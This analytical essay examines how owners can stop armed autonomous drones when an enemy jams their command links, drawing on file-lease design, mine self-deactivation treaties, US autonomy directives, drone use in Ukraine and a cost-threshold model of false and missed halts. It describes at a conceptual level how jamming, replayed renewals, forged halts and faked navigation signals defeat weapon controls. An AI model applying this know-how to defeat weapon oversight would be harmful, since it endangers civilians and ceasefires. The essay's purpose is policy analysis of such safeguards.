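An enemy who can predict when renewals will be sent does not have to jam continuously. If each renewal takes ten seconds to send and one goes out exactly every five minutes, an enemy who knows the schedule can block them all by jamming for a thirtieth of the time. Headquarters can prevent this by sending renewals at irregular intervals.

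Besides withholding renewals, headquarters can send an authenticated halt command. The drones stop within seconds if the command gets through, and otherwise when their permissions run out. However, adding this command allows a thief with the key to forge a halt.

### Leases

Computer scientists met a similar problem with shared files. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a network in which computers keep local copies of files from a central server. The server should not change a file while a computer is still relying on the old copy, but that computer may have crashed or lost its connection. The paper's solution is the lease, which gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. For example, a workstation that receives a program file with a ten-second lease can use its copy for that time without asking the server. Before installing a new version, the server asks every leaseholder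 for approval. If one does not answer, the server waits until that lease expires and then installs the new version.

The server can therefore be sure that the old copy is out of use without hearing from the computer that held it. Expiring permissions give headquarters the same assurance about its drones. Suppose headquarters sent its last renewal at 11:55 and wants to move an ambulance convoy across the drones' sector. The convoy can leave at 12:25 even if no drone has replied, provided that the drones' clocks and firing circuits work and nobody else holds the key. The two generals could not get this assurance however many messages they exchanged.

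Gray and Cheriton also compared long and short leases. With a lease of zero length, a computer must check with the server every time it uses a file. With an infinite lease, it relies on its copy until it receives a cancellation from the server. The prototype of the Andrew file system checked every time, which overloaded the server. The revised version in effect used infinite leases, so a computer that lost its connection could go on working with an out-of-date file. In the system that Gray and Cheriton measured, a ten-second lease cut the checking traffic to a tenth of what zero-length leases produced, and the server's total load was only 4.5% higher than with infinite leases.

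An owner of drones should not expect such a comfortable middle setting. When a file lease expires, the computer is briefly delayed while it asks for a new one, but when a drone's permission expires under jamming, the infantry below loses its cover until the jamming ends. Gray and Cheriton also assumed that failures were rare, and they excluded failures in which part of the system behaves maliciously.

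Some file-lease methods still apply to drones. For files that everybody uses, the server can broadcast one lease extension to all computers at regular intervals. When it needs to change a file, it leaves that file out of the next broadcast and waits for the old leases to expire. Headquarters could likewise renew all forty drones in one transmission and retire a faulty drone by leaving it off the list. A server that restarts after a crash with no record of its leases waits for the longest term it could have granted before it allows any changes. A reserve headquarters that takes over from a destroyed one would also have to wait, treating every drone as dangerous until T has passed since the old headquarters could last have sent a renewal.

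A lease holder whose clock runs slow will keep using the lease after it has expired on the server's clock. A drone whose clock loses six minutes in every hour would keep using a 30-minute permission for more than 33 minutes. Ordinary quartz clocks drift by only a few seconds a day, so accidental drift matters little over 30 minutes.

Gray and Cheriton noted that a file server can state a lease as a duration, as long as the clocks run at roughly the right speed. A permission to attack needs an expiry time, because an enemy can deliberately delay a renewal by recording it near the transmitter while jamming it near the drone, then playing it back later. A counter in the message does not catch this, since the drone has never seen that number before. Suppose a third party that wants the war to continue records the 11:55 renewal and plays it back at 12:20. If the message reads "attack for 30 minutes",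 the drone fights until 12:50. If it reads "attack until 12:25", the drone stops when headquarters expected it to. The drone then has to know the time of day, and it should keep that time on its own clock, because an enemy can fake the time signal from navigation satellites.

### Losses that come together

Some renewals will be lost to faults and interference even without an enemy. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of going missing. In every row of the table, the sixth renewal arrives just as the old permission runs out, so if the designer allows a few seconds' margin for it, a drone stops by accident only when six in a row go missing. The chance of that is 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million, for each window of six. If all forty drones flew round the clock with a renewal every five minutes, an accidental halt would occur about once in three months. With three-minute permissions,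 renewed every 30 seconds, there would be ten times as many windows and an accidental halt about every ten days.

Real losses are rarely independent. A drone that flies behind a ridge loses every renewal until it comes out, and one with a broken antenna loses them all until it lands. If the transmitter at headquarters has no power, all forty drones lose every renewal at once. Forty drones in continuous flight accumulate 960 hours a day, so if each drone has an outage of half an hour or more only once in 1,000 flying hours, the fleet would have about one accidental halt a day. That is roughly ninety times as many as the independent losses would cause.

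The two kinds of loss also need different remedies. If losses are independent, sending renewals twice as often means that twelve in a row have to go missing, which reduces the odds to one in a trillion. More frequent renewals do not help during a long outage, such as when a drone is behind a ridge, so the owner needs a longer T or a second route that does not fail along with the first. An owner choosing T therefore needs to measure how long the outages on its links last, because the overall share of lost messages is a poor guide to their length.

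### Limits set before launch

An owner can also load one permission before take-off and never renew it. The permission might limit the drones to attacking before six in the evening, inside a box on the map, or against tracked vehicles, or to firing two of their four missiles. An enemy then has no message to forge or block, as with autonomous flight termination on rockets.

The owner can't change the limits after launch either. If headquarters launches long-endurance drones at dawn with a 6 p.m. limit, and the governments agree at 11 a.m. to a ceasefire at noon, the drones can keep attacking for six hours after it starts. If there is no ceasefire and an armoured column arrives at 6:30 p.m., the drones won't attack it. An enemy who learns the time limit, perhaps by watching the drones for a few days, can wait until it has passed.

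Preset limits also differ in how easily an enemy can interfere with them. A time limit needs only a clock inside the drone. An area limit needs the drone's position, which usually comes from satellite signals that an enemy can jam or imitate. A target limit depends on recognition software, which a decoy or a tarpaulin may mislead. Combining different kinds of limits can make up for the weaknesses of each. For example, a drone that could fly 50 kilometres during a 30-minute permission can also be given an area limit that keeps it closer.

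### A century of mines that switch themselves off

Mines are the oldest weapons for which governments have required preset limits. A 1907 Hague convention, whose text the US State Department publishes, set three such rules for weapons at sea. It banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes once they had missed their target. The first rule is a timeout of up to an hour that starts when control ends. The other two apply after a physical event that the weapon can detect, such as a snapped cable.

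The convention had little direct force. According to the legal article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, it has never been strictly applicable in any war since, and it covers only contact mines, which in effect excludes modern mines that sense a ship without touching it. The article concludes that the convention still influenced the customary law on sea mines.

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on mines and booby-traps, sets numerical limits on how often land mines may fail to disable themselves. The strictest limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that makes it inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out for good. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work after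 120 days. If self-destruction fails in the full 10% of cases allowed and the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail in at most 1% of cases.

Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standard unless soldiers monitor them inside a marked and fenced area and clear them before leaving. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the treaty requires similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no failure rates.

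One American anti-personnel mine, delivered by artillery shell, combines self-destruction with self-deactivation. It needs current from its battery to fire. A timer set at the factory blows the mine up after 4 or 48 hours, and the mine also destroys itself if the battery falls below a certain level. If neither happens, the battery is flat after 14 days and the mine cannot fire. Soldiers laying other models can choose the timer setting, from four hours to 15 days according to *Cranes Big Bang Furthers End of Land Mines* (1998), a Defense Department news story.

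The United States' *Information on Technical Measures Related to AV Mines* (2002), a paper for negotiations on anti-vehicle mines, explains why American officials wanted mines to have both a self-destruct timer and a battery that runs down. The timer has to act to make the mine safe, so if it breaks, the mine remains lethal. The mine needs a working battery to function, so a battery failure leaves it safe. The battery is therefore fail-safe in the same way as a railway signal. But it runs down slowly and at no exact hour, so a commander cannot plan an advance around it, and it leaves a dead mine in the ground. The timer destroys the mine at a precise hour. The officials estimated that the two together would add less than 20 dollars to the cost of a new design.

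The same paper reports tests of 35,093 anti-personnel and 31,165 anti-vehicle mines on proving grounds, with none still live after 15 days. These 66,258 trials without a failure are strong evidence of reliability, but they show only that fewer than about one mine in 22,000 fails, at 95% confidence and assuming that the tested mines resemble the ones in service. The paper also claims that American self-destruct mechanisms are 99.9999% reliable, or one failure in a million. Showing that by trial alone would require testing about three million mines without a failure.

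The mines' reliability in combat is harder to judge. According to the United States, its forces used 165,030 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War, and clearance teams later found 1% of them, about 1,650. US officials said that the mines found had broken and never become active, and that none had worked after its self-destruct time. They argued that even if the timer had failed in every one, the mines would have beaten the treaty's requirements tenfold. That is true of the 30-day limit of 10%, but it is true of the 120-day limit of one in a thousand only if the batteries had also run down as designed.

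Other accounts are less certain. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, described the effect of these mines in the Gulf War as unknown. The auditors put the number used at about 118,000, according to *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, an article from the American watchdog group POGO. The Department of Defense (2004) objected that the auditors' draft rested on assertion and speculation. Deminers in at least 28 countries have reported clearing American-made anti-personnel mines, including self-destructing types, according to Landmine Monitor's *United States*. These reports do not give a failure rate, since a cleared mine may already have been dead, but deminers cannot safely assume that and have to treat each mine they find as live.

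A timer also limits only how long a mine is dangerous, and while it runs, the mine cannot distinguish a tank from a bus. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) describes visual evidence that American forces may have used anti-vehicle mines from the air-dropped Gator system in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. An owner who wants to switch a minefield off early still needs a halt channel. An earlier edition of Landmine Monitor's *United States* mentions "on/off" systems that soldiers could activate by remote control when a threat appeared and deactivate when it passed. An enemy could try to jam or forge the signal, as with the drones.

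### Weapons that wait for a condition

A weapon can also have a limit that depends on what other people do. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", an idea they credit to a 1987 work by Drexler. These weapons have built-in constraints that limit or prevent their use in attack. For example, they might be able to fire only after sensors detect an attack on their owner. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If a country's weapons could not fire first, its rivals would not have to rely on its promises.

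The proposal depends on three demanding conditions. Rivals would have to be confident that the weapons had the constraint, and that nobody was removing it or building replacements without it. The constrained weapons would have to make up a large share of the arsenal, since otherwise the owner could attack with the rest. Neither side should be able to deceive the weapons about whether an attack had taken place.

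The last condition is the hardest, because both sides have a motive to cheat. An owner planning a first strike could feed the sensors false signs of an attack to unlock its own weapons. An enemy planning one could hide the signs of its attack, so that the owner's weapons stayed locked. This would cause a false halt without any jamming of the owner's command links. Patell and Guest add that the two sides might have trouble agreeing on the conditions, because each would argue for those it privately knew how to fake.

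They expect simpler constraints to hold up better. To decide whether a war has begun, a weapon has to interpret much ambiguous evidence, while a geographical limit only requires it to determine its position. Their example is a Minuteman III missile that would disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, even though its target was within range. This limit is easier to check and harder to dispute, but it still depends on a correct position reading.

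Patell and Guest also consider the reverse arrangement, in which evidence that a country has struck first automatically locks or destroys some of its own assets. An enemy could then cause a false halt by faking evidence of a strike. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the UN sanctions on Iran. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, if a participant reported serious non-compliance, the sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. The relief therefore depended on a permission whose renewal any permanent member could veto.

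The forty drones could use a line on the map as their condition, attacking only vehicles that have crossed the front towards the infantry. An enemy that keeps the ceasefire stays on its own side, so a drone that never received the noon halt has nothing to attack. An enemy that jams the drones at ten in the morning gains nothing, because a column that crosses the line is still a target. In return, the owner gives up attacks on vehicles gathering behind the front. An enemy that can falsify a drone's position may get a column across while the drone still places the column on the far side. A third party that wants the war to continue can send a lorry over the line after noon and film the drones attacking it. If the ceasefire allows ambulances to cross, the owner must order the drones to spare vehicles they would normally attack, and a jammer can block that order.

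## Stopping some functions and not others

A drone that attacks only vehicles on the near side of a line has lost only part of its freedom of action. Its owner can also limit it more finely, function by function. Flying, sensing, self-defence, attacking operator-assigned targets and choosing new targets are separate functions, and each can have its own default when the link is lost. A drone that stops attacking when jammed but keeps flying and filming is in a partial halt.

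### A default for each function

If headquarters can assign particular vehicles to the forty drones, in addition to those the drones find themselves, the jamming dilemma applies to each function separately.

| Function | What the enemy gains by jamming, if the function stops | What the owner loses, if the function continues after a blocked halt |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Drones that land or fall where the enemy can collect them | Control over where the drones go, and perhaps the ceasefire if they cross a border |
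| Sensing and recording | Movements that no drone records, even for later use | Little, unless the ceasefire also forbids reconnaissance |
| Self-defence | Drones it can shoot down without risk | The ceasefire, if a drone fires on a crew that was only tracking it |
| Attacking assigned targets | Escape for any vehicle that switches on a jammer in time | One attack for each target still on a drone's list |
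| Choosing new targets | Free movement through the sector while the jammer runs | Up to four missiles per drone |

Of a drone's functions, choosing new targets does the most harm if it continues, and the enemy gains the most by stopping it. Suppose the drones stop choosing targets when they lose their link but finish attacks already under way, and an attack takes a minute from the choice of target to impact. If the jammer starts at 11:50, the last attack ends by 11:51, nine minutes before the ceasefire, even if the noon order never arrives. Only a drone that loses its link in the last minute before noon can hit anything afterwards, and only once.

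At ten in the morning the same default still lets the enemy cause a false halt by jamming, though a shorter one than if the drones flew home. Drones that stay over the sector can attack again as soon as a valid message gets through. If they return to a base 20 kilometres away at 100 kilometres an hour, 12 minutes of jamming takes them out of action for 24 minutes, plus the time it takes to change their batteries.

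Headquarters could shorten the false halt further by assigning vehicles to each drone before the jamming starts. But a drone with four assigned vehicles can use all its missiles without a link, so up to 160 missiles could again be fired after noon. The assignments also go out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. An owner can limit both problems by making each assignment expire, say after ten minutes. Longer assignments help against a jammer but make the drone more likely to attack the wrong vehicle, or to attack after the war has stopped.

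Leaving self-defence on during a partial halt could restart the fighting. From the ground, a partially halted drone looks the same as one that is still searching for targets. An enemy air defence crew that has heard about the ceasefire may still track the drone with radar as a precaution, and a drone that treats tracking as an attack would fire on the crew. A third party could also provoke the drone on purpose. If the owner has self-defence switch off when the link is lost, the enemy can jam the drones and then shoot them down without being fired on. The owner would lose only machines, but the choice would be much harder for a crewed vehicle.

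The functions also depend on one another. The camera that finds lorries may also help the drone avoid hillsides, so a halt that cuts power to the camera could cause a crash. Five functions that can each be on or off have 32 combinations, some of them useless or dangerous, such as choosing targets with the sensors off. The firing circuit is the easiest part to disable on its own, because the drone doesn't need it to fly.

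### When the default for flying fails

Separate defaults help only if each one works. On 2 August 2010 operators in southern Maryland lost the link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unarmed U.S. Navy helicopter drone, a little over an hour into a test flight. The aircraft should have carried out a programmed lost-link procedure, which is a fail-safe default. Instead it flew about 23 miles towards Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. The operators switched to a spare ground control station, a fail-operational measure, then recovered the link and brought the aircraft home. The Navy blamed a software fault for the failure of the lost-link procedure.

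On 13 September 2009 a crew lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The Reaper stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. The U.S. Air Force announced that one of its crewed aircraft had taken "proactive measures" to bring the drone down in a remote part of northern Afghanistan. Later accounts add that an F-15E fighter hit the Reaper's engine with a missile, and that the drone's operators then regained their link to it and steered it into a mountain.

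The fighter served as a kind of halt channel. It did not depend on the Reaper's receiver or software, so jamming the command frequencies could not have blocked it. An owner could keep fighters ready to stop runaway drones in the same way, but forty drones might require forty interceptions over the front. In the first minutes after noon, enemy gunners would have good reason to mistake the fighters for attackers.

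The Pentagon's 2007 safety guide for people who develop and buy unmanned systems covers lost link in one sentence. After an unexpected loss or corruption of the command link, the system should go to a "pre-determined and expected state and mode". Each programme chooses the state. The Fire Scout did not meet this standard, because nobody expected it to fly towards Washington. But the standard would allow a drone to keep attacking until its missiles ran out, as long as its designers had planned this.

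Under a separate, stricter precept in the same guide, firing a weapon should require at least two independent, validated messages in the right order, neither of which originates on the machine carrying the weapon. A jammed drone could then launch only what its operators had already ordered. The forty drones could not meet this precept even with a perfect link, since they fire without human approval. The guide dates from a time when pilots controlled nearly all armed drones by radio.

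### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American policy on weapons that choose their own targets. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, the weapon can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator, so the definition would cover the forty drones. The directive excludes mines. It does not require a human to approve each attack, although many people believe it does, a misconception that Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, corrects in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and leaves open what is appropriate.

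Its nearest equivalent to a default is the requirement that a weapon complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. For example, if one of the drones is chasing a lorry that is about to leave the sector, it can use a working link to get the operator's decision on whether to follow. If the link is jammed, it has to break off.

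Jamming alone does not trigger this rule. At 12:05 a drone that never received the halt may still be inside its sector and within the hours set at launch, so it can attack a new vehicle without exceeding its programmed limits. Its commander no longer intends any attack, but the drone is still following the instructions loaded before take-off. The rule therefore works like any other limit set before launch, and an enemy could trigger it by faking satellite navigation signals.

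The directive's definitions are more demanding than this rule. Operators of an "operator-supervised" weapon must be able to intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon system fails. The definition of "failure" lists jamming and degraded communications among its causes. Together, these definitions mean that operators must be able to stop a supervised weapon even while an enemy is jamming it. The impossibility argument shows that, under total blocking, operators can do this only if the enemy can stop the weapon too. The Department of Defense seems to have recognised part of this problem, because it added in 2023 that minimising failure does not mean reducing risk to the lowest level "by never engaging targets".

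Senior officials must strike the balance. Three must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. They must consider likely enemy action. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, and that an official declined in 2023 to comment on individual systems. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which lost-link defaults the reviewers would accept.

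Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the directive's 2023 revision added clarifications but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The directive exempts supervised weapons from senior review when they defend a deployed drone or robot vessel against materiel targets, meaning equipment and not people. The exemption assumes a supervisor, but a drone whose link is jammed has none. If the drone attacks a radar vehicle as materiel, it will also hit any crew inside.

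Operators must also have clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions", and the plural "functions" allows for stopping only some of them. The directive also repeats one of the Pentagon's principles for military AI, which requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Neither provision specifies what should happen when the order to deactivate cannot reach the system.

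### The sentence that disappeared

The earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), did specify this for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an unmanned platform, its designers had to make sure that it did not select and engage targets by itself when communications were degraded or lost. It could still attack targets that an authorised operator had already selected. The weapon could therefore complete the function in the fourth row of the table but not start the one in the fifth.

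The 2023 edition cancelled the 2012 text and omits its explicit rule on lost link, though some people still cite the directive for it. Part of the protection survives in the definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids the senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone designed to start choosing targets when jammed has such a mode, so it needs the review. The 2012 rule was not absolute either, since senior officials could approve weapons that fell outside it. The practical difference may be small, but an engineer now has to work out the lost-link requirement from a definition.

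Human Rights Watch objected to a different deletion. The 2012 directive aimed to prevent failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the 2023 text dropped the phrase. A Pentagon official said the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The deletion matters less for a halt channel than it may seem, because under the new text designers must still guard against unauthorised parties interfering with a weapon, which covers forging and theft. Human Rights Watch also considers it an improvement that the 2023 revision added a geographic limit to the existing time limit.

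On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) to update the directive within 90 days. The update is meant to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command", and the Pentagon must then review the directive every year. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, which leaves the 2023 text as the latest public one.

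Congress may write its own rule. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require weapons to have methods for intervention or termination, as well as fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. Returning a weapon to manual control is a sensible response to a software fault, but under jamming it would hand the drone to an operator who cannot reach it. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more freedom, and Liang judged the Senate text's prospects uncertain. The Senate draft would also set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the register recorded lost links, the Pentagon would have the data an owner needs to set a timeout.

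### Finishing the attack in Ukraine

Many armed drones in Ukraine now finish an attack after losing contact with their pilot. Pilots usually fly small attack drones by live video, which tends to fail in the last few hundred metres because the target may carry a jammer and because hills and trees block the radio signal as the drone descends. To deal with this, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and onboard software then follows it and steers the drone into it without a link.

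Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. She did not run a controlled trial, and pilots may use guided drones against easier targets. But even a rise from 20% to 70%, the smallest within her ranges, would multiply the hit rate by three and a half. The same year Auterion, an American drone software company, announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract, and said the kits could lock on to a target up to a kilometre away.

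The function the software has taken over determines how long the owner is unable to stop an attack. If the software takes over only for the last kilometre, for example, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 36 seconds.

| How the drone attacks | Who chooses the target | What the operator can call off once jamming starts | How long a missed halt can last |
|---|---|---|---|
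| A pilot steers by radio until impact | The pilot | Nothing, but the drone usually misses | Seconds |
| A pilot steers through an optical fibre | The pilot | Everything, until the fibre breaks | Seconds |
| Software finishes an attack the pilot has started | The pilot | Nothing | About 36 seconds from one kilometre |
| Software finds and attacks targets | The software | Nothing | Until the drone has attacked or its battery is empty |

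The pilot of a guided drone can usually break off the attack until the link fails, if the maker has provided a command for it. If what looked like a lorry turns out at 500 metres to be an ambulance, the pilot can call off the attack if the video is still working. Otherwise, the software will keep following the ambulance. The owner accepts about half a minute in which it cannot correct a mistake in exchange for a much higher hit rate.

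The longest missed halts belong in the last row. Weapons of that kind have reached the front, though it is hard to say how many. Just Security reports that Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it an autonomous loitering munition, a flying bomb that searches for a target before diving on it. It can reportedly choose and attack targets with no operator, even where the enemy is jamming its radio. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the signal, rank targets by camera and detonate on impact. Under the American definitions, whether such a drone counts as semi-autonomous depends on how narrow a group of targets its operator selected.

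Older cases are no clearer. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes that they were working autonomously. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), from the Turkish news site Anews, cautions that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack. Wreckage can show what a drone was able to do, but it seldom shows whether a person or the drone chose the target.

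Sometimes the operator's role depends on a setting. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator watches and can intervene. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. According to Just Security, the drones could therefore operate autonomously but are kept semi-autonomous by design and by standing procedure. An army that finds its drones idle under jamming may be able to change that procedure quickly.

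### A duty to be able to interrupt

Governments and campaigners have tried to make the ability to stop a weapon an obligation. The United States launched a political declaration on the military use of AI in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, which is not legally binding, states should be able to respond when a system shows unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating it. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for binding rules that include effective human supervision with "timely intervention and deactivation" and limits on targets, duration and area. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants a ban on weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews.

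The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the protocol on mines. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. At a review conference in Geneva that ended early on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations a month earlier.

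*UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 states at the conference supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (LB.ua, 2026) reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were prepared to accept one. Ukraine took this position even though its defence relies on drones that finish their attacks under jamming.

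Many military writers think that a weapon that stops when jammed is close to useless, because a competent enemy will jam it every time. Bondar's estimate that drones needing a pilot to the end miss most of the time gives them some support. American doctrine has moved in their direction. The Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets in April 2026 but did not publish the revision. According to Bloomberg's account, relayed in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the guidance anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, and warns that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Remote monitoring needs a link, so humans could not monitor these systems from a distance while the link was jammed. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical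 decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

The evidence from Ukraine supports only part of these writers' case. It shows the value of letting a drone finish an attack that a person has chosen, which the American rule of 2012 allowed and which leaves the owner unable to stop the drone for about half a minute. The case for letting a jammed drone choose new targets rests mainly on the fear that an enemy will do so first and on the shortage of pilots, since one operator could launch many such drones. Those may be good reasons, but a drone that misses a halt command could keep choosing targets until its battery runs out.

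Proposals for a duty to interrupt also leave a gap. A government could truthfully declare that its stop-on-command drone complies, because the drone can be deactivated while its radio works, but the drone would not stop for a ceasefire if its radio were jammed. If the experts in Geneva want the duty to hold under jamming, they will have to specify, function by function, what a weapon may do when it loses its link. A sentence like the one the Pentagon deleted would be a reasonable start. Inspectors could check compliance with it on a test range by switching off the transmitter and seeing whether the drone picks a new target. The test would cover only the software installed that day, which the owner could replace the next morning.

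## Weighing a false halt against a missed one

An inspector can test what a drone does when it loses its link, but its owner first has to decide what it should do. Let s be the chance that, when the drone hears nothing, its owner wants it to stop. Let F be the cost of a false halt and M the cost of a missed one. A drone that stops is wrong with probability 1 − s, so stopping costs (1 − s)F on average. Continuing costs sM. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

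s > F/(F + M).

If a missed halt is nine times as harmful as a false one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), so the drone should stop whenever s exceeds 10%. If a false halt is nine times as harmful as a missed one, the drone should stop only when s exceeds 90%.

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which a doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with M and H with F gives the rule for halts. Pauker and Kassirer's original paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds a middle range of probabilities in which the doctor should test first. Similarly, if a minute's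 delay does little harm, a drone could spend that minute trying a spare radio before it falls back on its default.

### A border patrol and an air defence battery

Suppose armed drones patrol a disputed border in peacetime. If one stops needlessly, raiders may slip across before guards arrive by road. If one fails to stop when it should, it may fire on the neighbouring country's soldiers and start a war. The owner judges a missed stop nine times as bad as a needless one. It also estimates that it would want a drone to stop in 20 of every 100 cases where the radio goes silent, because a fault that disables the radio may have damaged other electronics. Over 100 such cases, stopping every time would cause 80 needless stops, while continuing every time would cause 20 missed stops, which are as bad as 180 needless ones. The drones should therefore stop when the radio goes silent.

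For an air defence battery under attack, a false halt may do more harm than a missed one. A crew may have only 60 to 90 seconds between detecting a low-flying cruise missile and intercepting it, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments*. A battery that stops for two minutes could let through a missile it would have hit. Suppose a missed halt does one unit of harm, a false halt does nine, and the owner would want a stop in 5 of every 100 silences. Over those 100 silences, always stopping does 855 units of harm and always continuing does 5.

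The consequences are different for other batteries. Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops and expected a counterstrike. An Iranian air defence unit near Tehran's international airport then shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. According to Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), the operator had probably failed to align his equipment, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from Iraq, and he probably took it for a cruise missile. By Iran's account, he reported the target, received no reply and fired 20 seconds later. An Iranian general blamed the lack of reply on a clogged network or jamming. The Canadian investigators could not confirm that the operator had tried to report the target, and they faulted Iran's authorities for leaving the airspace open.

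According to Iran's final report, as quoted by World of Aviation, an operator who cannot reach the coordination centre and has no command to fire is "not authorised to fire". The unit's default on a lost link was therefore to hold fire, but the operator did not follow it. The threshold rule supports that default. If a cruise missile that got through would have killed 20 people, the operator should have held fire whenever the chance that his target was an airliner exceeded 20/196, or about 10%. Nine flights had already left the airport that morning. An owner can't choose one default for all its air defence batteries, because the costs and the value of s change with the battery's position.

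### What a jammer changes

The threshold rule assumes that s stays the same whichever default the owner chooses. Djulbegovic and colleagues note the matching assumption in medicine, that the probability of disease does not depend on the value of the outcomes. A harmful treatment does not make a disease more common, but jamming may well become more common if it stops the drones.

Suppose the raiders learn that the border drones stop when they receive no signal. They buy jammers and silence a drone 900 times a year, whenever they want to cross. If there are also 100 accidental silences a year, the owner wants a stop in only 20 of 1,000, so s falls from 20% to 2%. Stopping on silence now produces a loss of 980 a year. If the drones continued on silence, the raiders would gain nothing by jamming, so only the accidental silences would remain, with a loss of 180. Stopping is the better default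 when every silence is accidental, but here its loss is more than five times that of continuing.

If the owner switches to continuing, the raiders stop jamming. All the silences are accidental again, s returns to 20%, and last year's records suggest that stopping would lead to smaller losses. An owner who follows the records will switch back, and the raiders will resume jamming. The owner should instead compare the expected losses under each default once the raiders have adapted to it. Continuing is better on that comparison, even though the records will always make stopping look better.

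Some jammers don't adapt. The company in the trench, for example, transmits whether or not the drones stop, so its jamming affects them much as bad weather does. The owner can then treat the jamming like an accident and use the ordinary rule.

### The game between jammer and default

Unlike the raiders, a third party that wants a war to continue may jam when the owner is trying to stop its drones. An owner that does not know who might jam can plan for an opponent who jams at whichever moment does more damage. The table shows the owner's loss.

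| | Opponent jams when the owner wants to continue | Opponent jams when the owner wants to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Drone stops on silence | F | 0 |
| Drone continues on silence | 0 | M |

If the opponent knows the default, the owner loses F by stopping and M by continuing, so it should choose the smaller loss, which requires no estimate of s. With M at nine times F, the drones should stop. The raiders would never jam a halt they wanted, so against them only the first column applies, and the drones should continue. An owner therefore needs to know who is likely to jam the channel, as well as how much it would lose from each error.

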